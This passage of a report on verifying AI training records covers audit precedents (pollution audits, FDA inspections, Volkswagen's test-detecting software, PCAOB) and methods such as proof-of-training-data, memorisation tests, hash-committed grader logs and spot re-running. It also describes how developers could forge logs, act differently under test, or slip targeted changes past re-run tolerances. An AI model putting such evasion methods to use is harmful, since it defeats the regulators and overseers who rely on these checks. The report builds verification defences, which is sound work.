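The plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

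Because the researchers changed several things at once, they cannot say how much of the effect came from changing who paid. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that linking the two mattered. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat readings, since auditors could have kept the extra money and reported as before. With repeat readings alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still have had a reason to be lenient. The researchers also warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

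A legislature could copy this design for AI. The regulator would assign auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat part of each audit. Assignments would probably have to last several years, because auditors need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues also suggest multi-year assignments for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

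The second team would also have weaker evidence than the engineering colleges, which took new samples from the plant. When checking the example rule, it would read the same logs of graders' inputs as the first auditor. It could therefore catch an auditor who had skipped the work or softened the findings, but not a developer that had altered the logs. If developers behave like the plants in Gujarat, even accurate audits will change little unless the penalties are severe, and the fines in the American state laws are not.

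### Drug factories and their records

Drug regulators do not rely on testing the finished product. Testing usually destroys the tablets, so a manufacturer can check only a small sample of each batch and can easily miss a fault that affects a few tablets.

American rules therefore also govern how manufacturers make drugs. A manufacturer must validate its process, which means showing, usually with several full-size batches, that the process reliably produces drugs of the required quality. It then keeps a record of every batch, listing the ingredients by lot and weight, the equipment, the results of tests during production, and the people who carried out and checked each significant step. The manufacturer also compares the amount it produced with the amount the ingredients should have yielded, and must investigate any unexplained difference.

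*Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how FDA inspectors check drug plants. Before the FDA approves a drug, inspectors may visit to confirm that the manufacturing records in the application are authentic and that the plant is keeping the commitments made in the application. On routine visits, they examine systems that affect many drugs, including materials, production, quality control and the laboratory. They also visit when something has gone wrong. In 2022, for example, the FDA began investigating contaminated eye drops that had led to deaths and loss of vision, and its inspectors found that the plant had not followed its procedures for preventing contamination.

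An inspector who doubts a batch record can compare it with the storeroom's records, the equipment logs and the laboratory's raw data, so a forger has to keep all of them consistent. An AI auditor could likewise check a grader's logs against other company records. Some manufacturers still falsify data, and others refuse to cooperate. *FDA cites Amazon and others for selling unapproved drugs*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, mentions an FDA warning over falsified laboratory tests. Another RAPS article, *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*, reports that the FDA recently warned two Chinese makers of drug ingredients for refusing its requests for records.

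Advance notice gives a plant time to hide problems. The FDA has traditionally inspected American plants with little or no warning but given plants in India and China weeks or months of notice. Its inspectors abroad have also sometimes relied on translators the plant supplied. Partly for that reason, GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) questions whether foreign inspections are equivalent to domestic ones.

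Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, describes a working paper he wrote with three co-authors on the FDA's pilot programme of unannounced inspections in India. They compared results for the same plants with and without notice. The odds of the worst result, a finding of problems serious enough for regulatory action, were nearly 250 per cent higher without notice. For example, a plant with a 13 per cent chance of that result with notice, the rate for all FDA drug inspections in 2019, would have about a 34 per cent chance without notice.

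Advance notice may not explain the whole difference. The announced visits took place before the pilot and the unannounced ones during it, so other things could have changed in between. The FDA also decided to send two inspectors on each unannounced visit for safety, whereas most earlier visits had only one, and two people are likely to find more. The pilot should eventually give a cleaner comparison because, according to GAO, the FDA plans about 250 visits with at most 72 hours' notice and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. In 2024 the FDA expected to need several more years to finish. It said in 2025, before the results were in, that it would expand unannounced foreign inspections, and RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports a further rise this year.

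Surprise would matter even more in checking a current training run. A drug plant may need days to clean its equipment, but an AI developer could repair a faulty filter in minutes. Even an hour's notice might let the developer hide the fault from an inspector who examined only attempts made after the inspection began. The inspector should therefore ask for graders' inputs from a randomly chosen hour in the past month. With remote access, this would be cheaper than a surprise visit to a factory abroad because the regulator would not need flights or visas. But it would work only if the developer could not quickly rewrite its old logs.

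### Volkswagen's emissions software

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. The cars passed the test, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000.

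The software could detect the test because its conditions were fixed and known in advance. A car in a laboratory drives on rollers, so its wheels turn while nobody steers. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of the signals the software used: steering wheel position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure.

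*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, explains that manufacturers had to test cars again after production and that the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme indicated a problem with the Volkswagens.

The researchers who discovered the excess emissions had set out to show that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid West Virginia University to test three cars sold in America because it wanted to convince European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. The university tested the cars on the road and in the laboratory from March to May 2013, according to a timeline by its engine research centre, CAFEE (2019). Some of the cars far exceeded the limit on the road, but a BMW met it, so the standard was achievable. Volkswagen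 at first blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. Its engineers admitted the deception to California's regulator on 3 September 2015, more than two years after the road tests.

An AI auditor who checks a developer's filter in a trial run could be fooled the same way the EPA's laboratory was. A trial run is short, uses few machines and may contain unfamiliar tasks, so a dishonest developer could write code that removes the reasoning only under those conditions. Auditors can make this harder by collecting graders' inputs from real training runs at times the developer cannot predict. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA similarly began screening for software that behaves differently during tests, and told manufacturers that it might require extra tests.

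An AI developer could also give Volkswagen's first explanation, describing a deliberate leak of reasoning to its graders as a bug. The claim would be plausible because the leaks at Anthropic and OpenAI apparently were accidents. An investigator would need the history of the code to test it.

Outsiders caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests because they could drive its cars on public roads and measure the exhaust. They have no comparable access to a training run, so they depend on the developer's records or on an employee who is willing to talk.

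The case also shows that penalties do little to deter a company that expects to escape detection. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. American regulators had been pursuing manufacturers over similar devices since the 1970s, and Yacobucci lists a 1973 case against Volkswagen.

### Who checks the auditors?

In the United States, a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors of public companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 such clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and examine the work behind them. The most serious findings, known as Part I.A, mean that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been correct, just as an AI developer might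 have obeyed the example rule even though its auditor had read too few logs to know.

Such findings have been common. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* puts the rate for all inspected firms at 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024. The PCAOB picks many audits for inspection because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits.

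The latest results, published in August 2026, show a much larger fall. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the rate for the four largest firms was 8 per cent in the 2025 inspections. Deloitte and EY had 5 per cent each, PwC 9 per cent and KPMG 13 per cent. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had 34 and 33 per cent. The PCAOB also inspects audits of brokerage firms. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that it found faults in 66 per cent of those it selected in 2025.

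The largest firms' audits may not have improved as much as these figures suggest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that a drop from 20 to 8 per cent would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the board's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its members. The post suggests that the board or the Commission may have removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, credits the firms with meaningful progress.

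The public cannot settle this dispute because the rate depends on both how good the audits are and how strict the inspectors are. A body that oversaw AI auditors would have the same difficulty. It could measure the auditors' performance more directly by inserting a known number of leaks into copies of real grader logs and publishing the share each auditor found. The altered logs would have to look like any others, or auditors might read them with unusual care. The overseer would also need the auditors' working papers, which the Illinois law does not require anyone to hand over.

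### How far do the comparisons hold?

| Field | What a second checker can examine | What repeats | Can outsiders check without permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits | New samples of water and gas | Daily production | Rarely |
| Drug manufacturing | The plant, batch records and the drug | Batches | Partly, by testing drugs they buy |
| Car emissions | Any car of the same model | Cars | Yes |
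| Company accounts | The auditor's working papers | Yearly accounts | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Logs, code and checkpoints, if the developer kept them | Attempts within a run | No, they can test only the finished model |

The most obvious objection to these comparisons is that a factory repeats the same process thousands of times, while a frontier training run is nearly unique. A drug maker that has validated its process has good reason to expect the next batch to be sound. An AI developer's last run is weaker evidence about the next, which may use new tasks, new graders and a different training method.

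This matters less for the example rule than for most rules about training, because the filter repeats the same task throughout a run. Before the run, a developer could validate the filter in each training environment by feeding it attempts with known reasoning and confirming that none of the reasoning reached the grader. The developer would have to repeat the validation whenever it changed the filter, a grader or an environment. Drug makers must also show that their process still works after significant changes, but they make such changes far less often.

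Misreporting is also harder to detect when the standard is vague. The auditors and engineering colleges in Gujarat used the same methods to measure the same pollutants against fixed limits, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of misreporting. Two AI auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer's safety training was adequate, but they should rarely disagree about whether a grader's input contained the model's reasoning.

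The small number of frontier developers also limits how much a regulator can learn from experience. Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants, and the FDA had about 4,700 drug plants to inspect in 2024. With only a handful of companies, a regulator could not run a similar experiment on how to pay auditors. Assigning auditors at random would also do less to prevent close relationships, because the same few audit firms would keep working with the same few developers.

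In one respect, AI training should be easier to check than a factory. An auditor in Gujarat visited a plant on about three days a year, and nobody could later measure what the chimney had emitted on the other days. A developer can log every input to every grader, and a program can search the whole log. But the developer can also edit or delete the log, perhaps without leaving a trace. The checks that exposed the worst deception in these industries, the colleges' repeat readings and the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, did not depend on the company's records. A regulator checking a past training run has almost nothing except the developer's records to examine, so it needs a way to stop the developer from changing them afterward.

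## How can a training record be tied to the model it claims to explain?

A dishonest developer could give a verifier a training transcript with plausible data, working code and a full set of checkpoints, but have trained the model some other way. An inspector can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result with the program supplied. Retraining an AI model costs too much for that and, as Aguirre and Millet note, would not produce the same weights. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to tell a true transcript from a false one.

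### A proof built for ownership disputes

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to settle who trained a model when two parties claim it. The owner saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training and records the settings, which examples each step used, and a hash of those examples. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can recompute, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The owner encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date. In a dispute, the verifier re-runs the stretches of training in which the weights changed most and checks that the results come close to the saved checkpoints.

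Proof-of-learning assumes that a false claimant has stolen the model and may have the final weights and even the training data, but not the random choices the owner made during training. The scheme aims only to make producing a false record take at least as much work as honest training, and it failed to do so. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to produce false records with little work. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises weights.

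A developer trying to deceive a regulator may be better able to forge a training record than a thief who stole the model, because the developer trained the model and has every checkpoint and random seed. It may also be able to use more computing power to forge the record than it used to train the model.

If a run starts from an already trained model, Jia and colleagues' Proof-of-Learning requires a record for that model too, and so on back to random starting weights. This part of the scheme is still useful to a regulator, because a record of reinforcement learning alone would leave most of a model's history unexplained. But long chains give an honest developer more chances to fail by accident. A developer with a 95 per cent chance of passing each check would pass five in a row only 77 per cent of the time.

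### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined a stricter problem that fits the regulator's position. A developer trains a model on some dataset and then gives the verifier a transcript, which may name a different one. A Proof-of-Training-Data is a procedure for training and checking that meets two requirements:

- The verifier accepts a true transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
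- The verifier rejects a transcript that names a false dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₂, however much computing the developer can feasibly spend on it.

The rate of false alarms, δ₁, and the rate of successful lies, δ₂, should both be far below one half. In Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary model, the deterrence factor ε, which is the probability of catching a cheater, is at least 1 − δ₂.

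To meet this definition, a protocol needs two properties, which Choi and colleagues call uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means the developer cannot find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights. The forged batches that Thudi and colleagues described would violate it, because recomputing each step with them still leads to the next checkpoint. Faithfulness means the verifier detects checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data, such as ones the developer invented.

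Repeating the whole training run would expose invented checkpoints, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. So Choi and colleagues look for checks that need less computing, and accept that these will almost certainly fail to detect a transcript that misreports only a few training examples.

### Deriving the seed from the data

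The defence of uniqueness takes away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. It works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every item in its dataset.
2. It joins these hashes together, adds a random number of its own, and hashes the result to get the seed.
3. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the model's starting weights.
4. Another public generator turns the same seed into the order of the data. The developer leaves the last items in that order out of training, for use in later tests.
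5. The verifier recomputes the seed from the hashes and checks that it gives the declared starting weights and order.

With H for the hash function, d₁ to dₐ for the items, r for the developer's random number and ∘ for joining, the seed is:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

The number r lets a developer run several experiments on the same data. If the developer later changes even one character of one document, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the position of every item. To construct replacement data, a forger would need to know the weights at the point when the model was trained on each item, but any replacement reshuffles the items. The verifier still has to confirm that the checkpoints follow the declared order, using the memorisation test described below.

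The argument that nobody can find a random start that leads to a chosen set of weights is less complete. Choi and colleagues argue that a network's internal units can be swapped without changing its behaviour, so training could end equally well at any of a vast number of different sets of weights. A random start is therefore very unlikely to lead to one particular set. This assumes that the sets lie far apart, which is not true of every network, and the researchers leave a proof to future work.

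### The memorisation test

When a training step improves the model's predictions for a batch of texts, part of the improvement is general and part is specific to those texts. The specific part fades as later batches change the weights in other ways. A checkpoint should therefore predict its most recent training texts unusually well.

Choi and colleagues measure this with the model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text. For a text d and a checkpoint with weights W, memorisation is:

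M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

The verifier calculates how much M increases between the checkpoints before and after the segment in which the developer claims to have used the text d. Suppose that the average held-out loss falls from 3.10 to 3.09 over the segment, while the loss on d falls from 3.12 to 3.02. M then rises by 0.09, from −0.02 to 0.07. General improvement accounts for little of the drop in loss on d, so the model probably trained on d.

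A single text is too noisy to test the declared order, so the verifier samples many. If the declared order is false, each text from the segment has an even chance of showing an increase above the median for all training texts. Chance alone would then put 65 or more of 100 sampled texts above the median less than once in 500 attempts.

The verifier can use a similar calculation to put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Skipped texts behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should show increases as small as those of the lowest tenth of held-out texts. If the developer skipped half of a segment, at least 5 per cent of the segment's texts would fall in that range. The verifier estimates the largest fraction that the developer could have skipped by dividing the share of the segment's texts in that range by 10 per cent.

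The researchers tested these ideas on GPT-2, an early OpenAI design. They trained a version with 124 million parameters (weights) on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 checkpoints after the start. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose makers had published the exact order of the training data. In the true records, memorisation of each segment was on average strongest at the checkpoint immediately after it. They then simulated four kinds of false record.

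| False record | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| Parts of two runs presented as one | An abrupt change in the weights at the join, and no trace in later checkpoints of the data declared before it |
| Invented checkpoints | No match between the checkpoints and the data declared for them, even with only 1 per cent of the data sampled |
| Extra data left out of the record | Nothing in the memorisation test, but an unusually large change in the weights, which re-running the segment confirmed as suspicious |
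| Declared data that the developer had skipped | A higher estimate of skipped data than in honest segments, even when only 5 per cent was missing |

The memorisation test misses extra data because the verifier cannot test texts it has never seen. In the GPT-2 experiments, re-running the segment revealed the extra data when it was 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent more data from a different source (computer code). If a developer had added data throughout the run, no single segment would stand out, but re-running a few segments at random would probably expose the additions.

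The new tests take about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the original training when the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data. The verifier needs losses for the sampled texts at two checkpoints, plus losses for equally large samples of held-out texts and of training texts in general. This requires running the model on 4 per cent as many texts as training used. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the compute of a training step, which brings the total to 1.3 per cent, not including the compute for re-running segments.

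Memorisation was clearer in the larger models. It weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, and almost disappeared in the smallest Pythia model, but was still clear in the largest. The trend with model size is encouraging, though a billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, that the order of the training data also leaves a trace in finished models. They tested whether a model predicts texts from late in its training slightly better than texts from early on. The correlation was tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but clearly detectable with up to a million snippets of text. The test worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Because the developer shuffled the data at random, the researchers could calculate exactly how often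 an unrelated model would show this pattern by chance. Zhang and colleagues had found no such false-alarm rate for ordinary membership inference.

The test found a discrepancy in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that researchers had commonly used to study how training works. According to its documentation, the model had trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its predictions followed the order of the version that still had them. The probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. The discrepancy may well have been an honest mistake.

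The trace also survived further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues examined more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, the probability of a chance match with the original training order was at most about one in 100 million. A verifier could use such a match to confirm that a model descends from the pretraining run the developer declared, even if the developer disclosed only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The match would not rule out extra data or show how the later training worked.

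### What a false transcript can still hide

Choi and colleagues call their methods a first proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments can go undetected by every check, so the methods cannot show that a developer avoided a particular copyrighted book, or that nobody planted a hidden behaviour with a few examples. Small direct changes to the weights can also go undetected, and misreported settings might disguise larger changes.

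Baker and colleagues note that the developer's code might also be deceptive, since a program labelled as training might do something else when the verifier runs it. They suggest requiring developers to divide the code into standard parts, such as one that calculates the loss and one that updates the weights. The verifier could then run each part separately and replace the gradient calculation with its own. They also suggest storing the code and data securely so that inspectors can examine them again when better methods exist. A developer planning to deceive inspectors would then have to worry about future tests as well as current ones.

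The verifier also sees the training data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues propose running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, and cryptographers are working on proofs that would keep the data hidden. The verifier would need hardware that can re-run segments of the training, which may be hard to obtain if the developer uses specialised chips.

### Why reinforcement learning does not fit

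The example rule applies to reinforcement learning, which Choi and colleagues exclude from their protocol. The seed depends on a hash of the data, but in reinforcement learning the data is mostly attempts that the model has not yet made. A developer can commit to the list of tasks in advance, but not to the model's reasoning and answers.

The protocol allows data to arrive in large batches, each with a new seed, but this does not solve the problem. The defence relies on the developer not knowing what the weights will be when the model trains on each item. In reinforcement learning, the current weights produce the next batch, so the developer knows them when it decides which attempts to keep.

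The memorisation test also becomes less reliable. A model's most recent data includes unsuccessful attempts, which training makes less likely, so the model need not fit that data better. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested for changes in behaviour. It compared a model with its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, measuring how often each solved a task and how differently they responded. The method distinguished tasks used in training from unused ones with an AUC of about 0.8, though it did worse on tasks the earlier model could already solve. An auditor could use it to look for undeclared tasks, but it does not show what the graders read.

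Even a version of Proof-of-Training-Data that worked for reinforcement learning would not be enough to check the example rule. Its transcript would contain the attempts and their scores, and the verifier could confirm that training on them led to the recorded checkpoints. But the scores do not show what the grader had read, so the record must also include what the grader received.

No protocol published in 2025 or 2026 appears to solve this problem, although some work supplies parts of a solution. Baker and colleagues accept that a random data order does not suit reinforcement learning and list other constraints that might replace it. For instance, the verifier could supply an unpredictable value during the run and require later outputs to depend on it, which would show that the developer produced those outputs after receiving the value. They say it is unclear which constraints would be sufficient.

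The AI company Prime Intellect has used commitments in an actual reinforcement learning run. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on attempts generated on the computers of volunteers it did not trust (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Each attempt came with a commitment to the model's internal activity, recorded every 32 tokens. A checker could use the commitment to confirm that the right checkpoint had produced the attempt, up to 100 times faster than the attempt was generated. Making the commitments slowed generation by only about 1 per cent. A fixed formula chose each computer's tasks so that volunteers could not pick easy ones.

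These checks protected Prime Intellect from the volunteers, but they would not protect a regulator from the company running the training, because the system was built on the assumption that the company is honest. Jaghouar and colleagues also describe a check that the reported rewards fall within set limits, but it would not show whether a grader had read the reasoning.

### A log for the example rule

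Some developers already keep detailed reinforcement learning logs for their own purposes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends recording the model's full text, the total reward and its components, and the versions of the reward code and parser to catch models that earn rewards by cheating. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 training environments. *FSPO* (2026) links its results to the exact version of the code and flags changes that the version number doesn't reflect.

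For the example rule, the essential entry is the exact text that reached each grader. A useful log would hold the following for every attempt:

| Entry | What the verifier can check with it |
|---|---|
| Run, round and task, with a hash of the checkpoint that made the attempt | Whether the attempt belongs to the declared run |
| The whole attempt, including the chain of thought | What text to search for in the graders' inputs |
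| The exact input to every grader, including any model or person it consulted | Whether any reasoning reached a grader |
| Versions of the filter, parser and grader code, the settings, and a hash of any grader model's weights | Whether the approved versions ran, and how to run them again |
| Each grader's score and the final reward | Whether the same input gives the same score again |
| Whether training used the attempt, and in which step | Whether the log covers every attempt that changed the weights |

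*What Broke & Why* accepts logging only a sample of training attempts if the volume is too high. Sampling would weaken a check that a ban was followed, especially if the developer chose the sample. Storage should not be a serious obstacle. At about four bytes per token, the ten trillion tokens that Redwood's reviewer guessed for OpenAI's run would take 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Graders' inputs might double that.

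The developer should commit to the log as the run produces it. After each round of attempts, it hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. It sends this hash to the regulator before it updates the weights. The smaller Apertus model had 480 rounds, so at 32 bytes per hash the regulator would receive about 15 kilobytes for the entire run, without seeing the log's contents. Later, the regulator picks attempts at random. For each one, the developer discloses the entry and about a dozen hashes, which are enough to recompute the hash for that round. Choi and colleagues suggest the same structure, called a Merkle tree, for disclosing selected training data.

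Applying an idea from Baker and colleagues, the regulator could also answer each hash with a random number that the developer must use to select the next round's tasks. This would prevent the developer from preparing the log before the run or writing it afterwards.

A careless developer would record a leak in such a log, where a simple search could find it. A developer that cut corners and discovered a leak in the third week could not remove it from the entries for the first two weeks. But a developer determined to deceive could write false entries from the start, recording an input without the reasoning while the real grader received the reasoning. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built a log with linked hashes for two simple control tasks and replayed the recorded actions to verify it. Liu warns that replay cannot establish that the record's maker was honest.

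The verifier can make such lies harder by running the logged version of the grader on the logged input. If the real grader read the reasoning and changed some scores because of it, those scores should differ from the rerun's. Like the test that changes only the reasoning, this check could miss small effects and graders that ignored the reasoning. The deceiver could also replace the logged scores with the ones the clean inputs would have earned. A verifier could detect this by re-running part of the training from a saved checkpoint, because the model was trained on the real scores and the false ones should not reproduce the next checkpoint.

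## What does re-running part of the training prove?

If a developer's record is true, a verifier who repeats a recorded stretch of training should end up with nearly the same weights. Spot reproduction tests this on a few stretches. It needs far less computing than repeating the whole run, and it can expose a fabricated record.

### A single check, step by step

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, describe a procedure for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. A regulator could follow the same steps:

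1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and hashes a record of every step.
2. When training ends, the developer hands over a final hash that commits it to the whole record.
3. Only then does the verifier choose, at random, which steps to check.
4. For each chosen step, the developer supplies the last checkpoint before it and the data for the steps in between.
5. The verifier repeats those steps and compares the result with the record.

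The order matters because a developer that knew which steps the verifier would check could behave honestly in those and cheat elsewhere.

Besides the weights, the checkpoint has to contain the training software's running averages of past gradients, its position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of its random-number generator and its place in the dataset. Without these, a re-run would diverge from the original training even if the developer had reported that training honestly.

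If one step in a 200-step run is false, a verifier who checks ten steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The chance of finding at least one false step rises to 23 per cent if five are false and 41 per cent if ten are. Checking later steps does not reveal an earlier false one, because training that continues correctly from a corrupted checkpoint will pass, even though the false step can still affect the final model.

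Xia and colleagues tested the procedure on a 100-step training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, after planting two false reports and a skipped update in the run. The verifier accepted the first seven of its ten randomly chosen steps and rejected the eighth, where the recorded change in the weights was zero but the re-run produced a change of about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

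The researchers also tried checking steps more often if they had unusual losses or unusually large weight changes. This cut audit time by 49 or 67 per cent, depending on the number of false steps, when the cheat was a fourfold increase in the learning rate. But it made the audit 38 per cent slower when the developer skipped updates, because those steps did not look unusual. The researchers also set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the cheating was, which a real auditor would not have. Using a grader that reads the chain of thought might not produce unusual losses either, so a regulator enforcing the example rule should probably choose steps at random.

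### How close is close enough?

The verifier's result will rarely match the developer's exactly. Choi and colleagues measure the gap with a formula from the research on proof-of-learning:

error = ‖R − D‖ ÷ ½(‖R − S‖ + ‖D − S‖)

S is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, D is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and R is the verifier's result. The double bars mean the straight-line distance between two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Dividing by the average distance the two runs moved the weights makes errors comparable across long and short segments. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.02. Identical results have an error of 0, and two runs that moved equally far in unrelated directions have an error of about 1.4.

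The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance. It can choose the tolerance by repeating some honest training several times and measuring how much the results vary. A tight tolerance catches smaller deviations but causes more false alarms. If 1 per cent of honest segments fail, an honest developer has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure in 50 checks. Loosening the tolerance until only 0.1 per cent fail reduces that chance to 5 per cent, but it also lets a dishonest developer deviate further without being caught. The verifier should repeat a failed segment before accusing the developer.

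Choi and colleagues used this test to catch the undeclared data that their memorisation test had missed. A re-run on the declared data ended measurably further from the recorded checkpoint than honest re-runs did.

An unusually large change in the weights showed which segment to re-run. A developer could avoid such a change by replacing declared data with an equal amount of undeclared data. But the memorisation test can flag segments with missing data, and re-running those segments should then expose the substitution.

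### Why identical code gives different results

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result to −65,504 because the format can't represent −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

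Different chips add numbers in different orders. To multiply matrices, the main calculation in training, Nvidia's A100 chips add eight products to a running total and then add the next eight. The newer H100 chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit as they add. So the same multiplication can give slightly different results on the two chips.

Large training runs add another source of variation, because many chips combine their gradients. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-1B* that standard software adds the gradients in an order that depends on the size and layout of the cluster. When they repeated one such sum on a single chip, the result differed by about one part in 100 billion. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so even differences this small can grow. Most training software has a "deterministic" mode that gives the same result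 every time on the same machine, but the result may still differ on another type of chip.

### What can hide in the slack?

*OVIG* measured how much a dishonest trainer could do within the tolerance. The attacker knew the test in advance and, at each step, added a push towards a chosen wrong answer, as large as the test would allow. The targets were 100 answers that the model had got right by the narrowest margins.

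When the verifier used a simple distance test, the attacker's success depended on how many steps the verifier re-ran before comparing the weights. With Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, no attacks succeeded when the verifier compared after every step, 13 per cent succeeded at 100 steps, and all succeeded at 2,000 steps. With an image classifier, 60 per cent succeeded even at one step. More rounding differences build up over longer stretches even when the developer is honest, so the tolerance has to be wider. A single distance also adds up millions of small differences, which can mask a larger change in a few weights.

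The researchers calculated that comparing after every step of a million-step run would require about 100 terabytes of storage, even if the run trained only 25 million of the model's weights. Saving only every 2,000th step would reduce that to about 50 gigabytes.

OVIG compares gradients instead of weights. The verifier uses the same batch of data to calculate the gradient at its own result and at the developer's checkpoint, then looks at how the differences are distributed. Each part of the distribution, such as the median difference, has its own limit. The researchers set the limits by repeating honest training on ten types of chip and tripling the largest differences they found. None of the attacks succeeded, even at 2,000 steps. The test rarely rejected honest training, doing so at most 1.1 per cent of the time when the researchers reused limits from one dataset on another.

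The same researchers designed both the test and the attack, so a different attack might do better. The result for the simple distance test is more worrying for a regulator, because the attack changed a few chosen answers and left the model's overall accuracy almost unchanged. A grader that penalised only rare admissions of bad intentions would similarly target a small share of the model's outputs.

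### Making the re-run exact

If honest re-runs matched the record in every digit, the verifier would need no tolerance and any mismatch would be suspicious. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, built Open-1B to have this property. They rewrote the basic operations of training so that every type of chip adds in the same order, rounds at the same points and draws the same random numbers. They also fixed the order in which the cluster combined its gradients. A single ordinary computer, such as an Apple laptop, can then repeat any step by doing the work of all 48 chips in turn, and the hash of the result should match the published one.

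The team trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens this way. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and the team used the hashes to confirm that the steps it had to repeat produced the same results. Training was about five times slower than with standard software on the same cluster, and hashing added about six seconds to steps that typically took 28. To limit the slowdown, the team did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which made the model somewhat worse at predicting text.

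At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 chip would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and nearly two and a half years to repeat the whole run. They propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. A regulator could instead check a random sample of steps.

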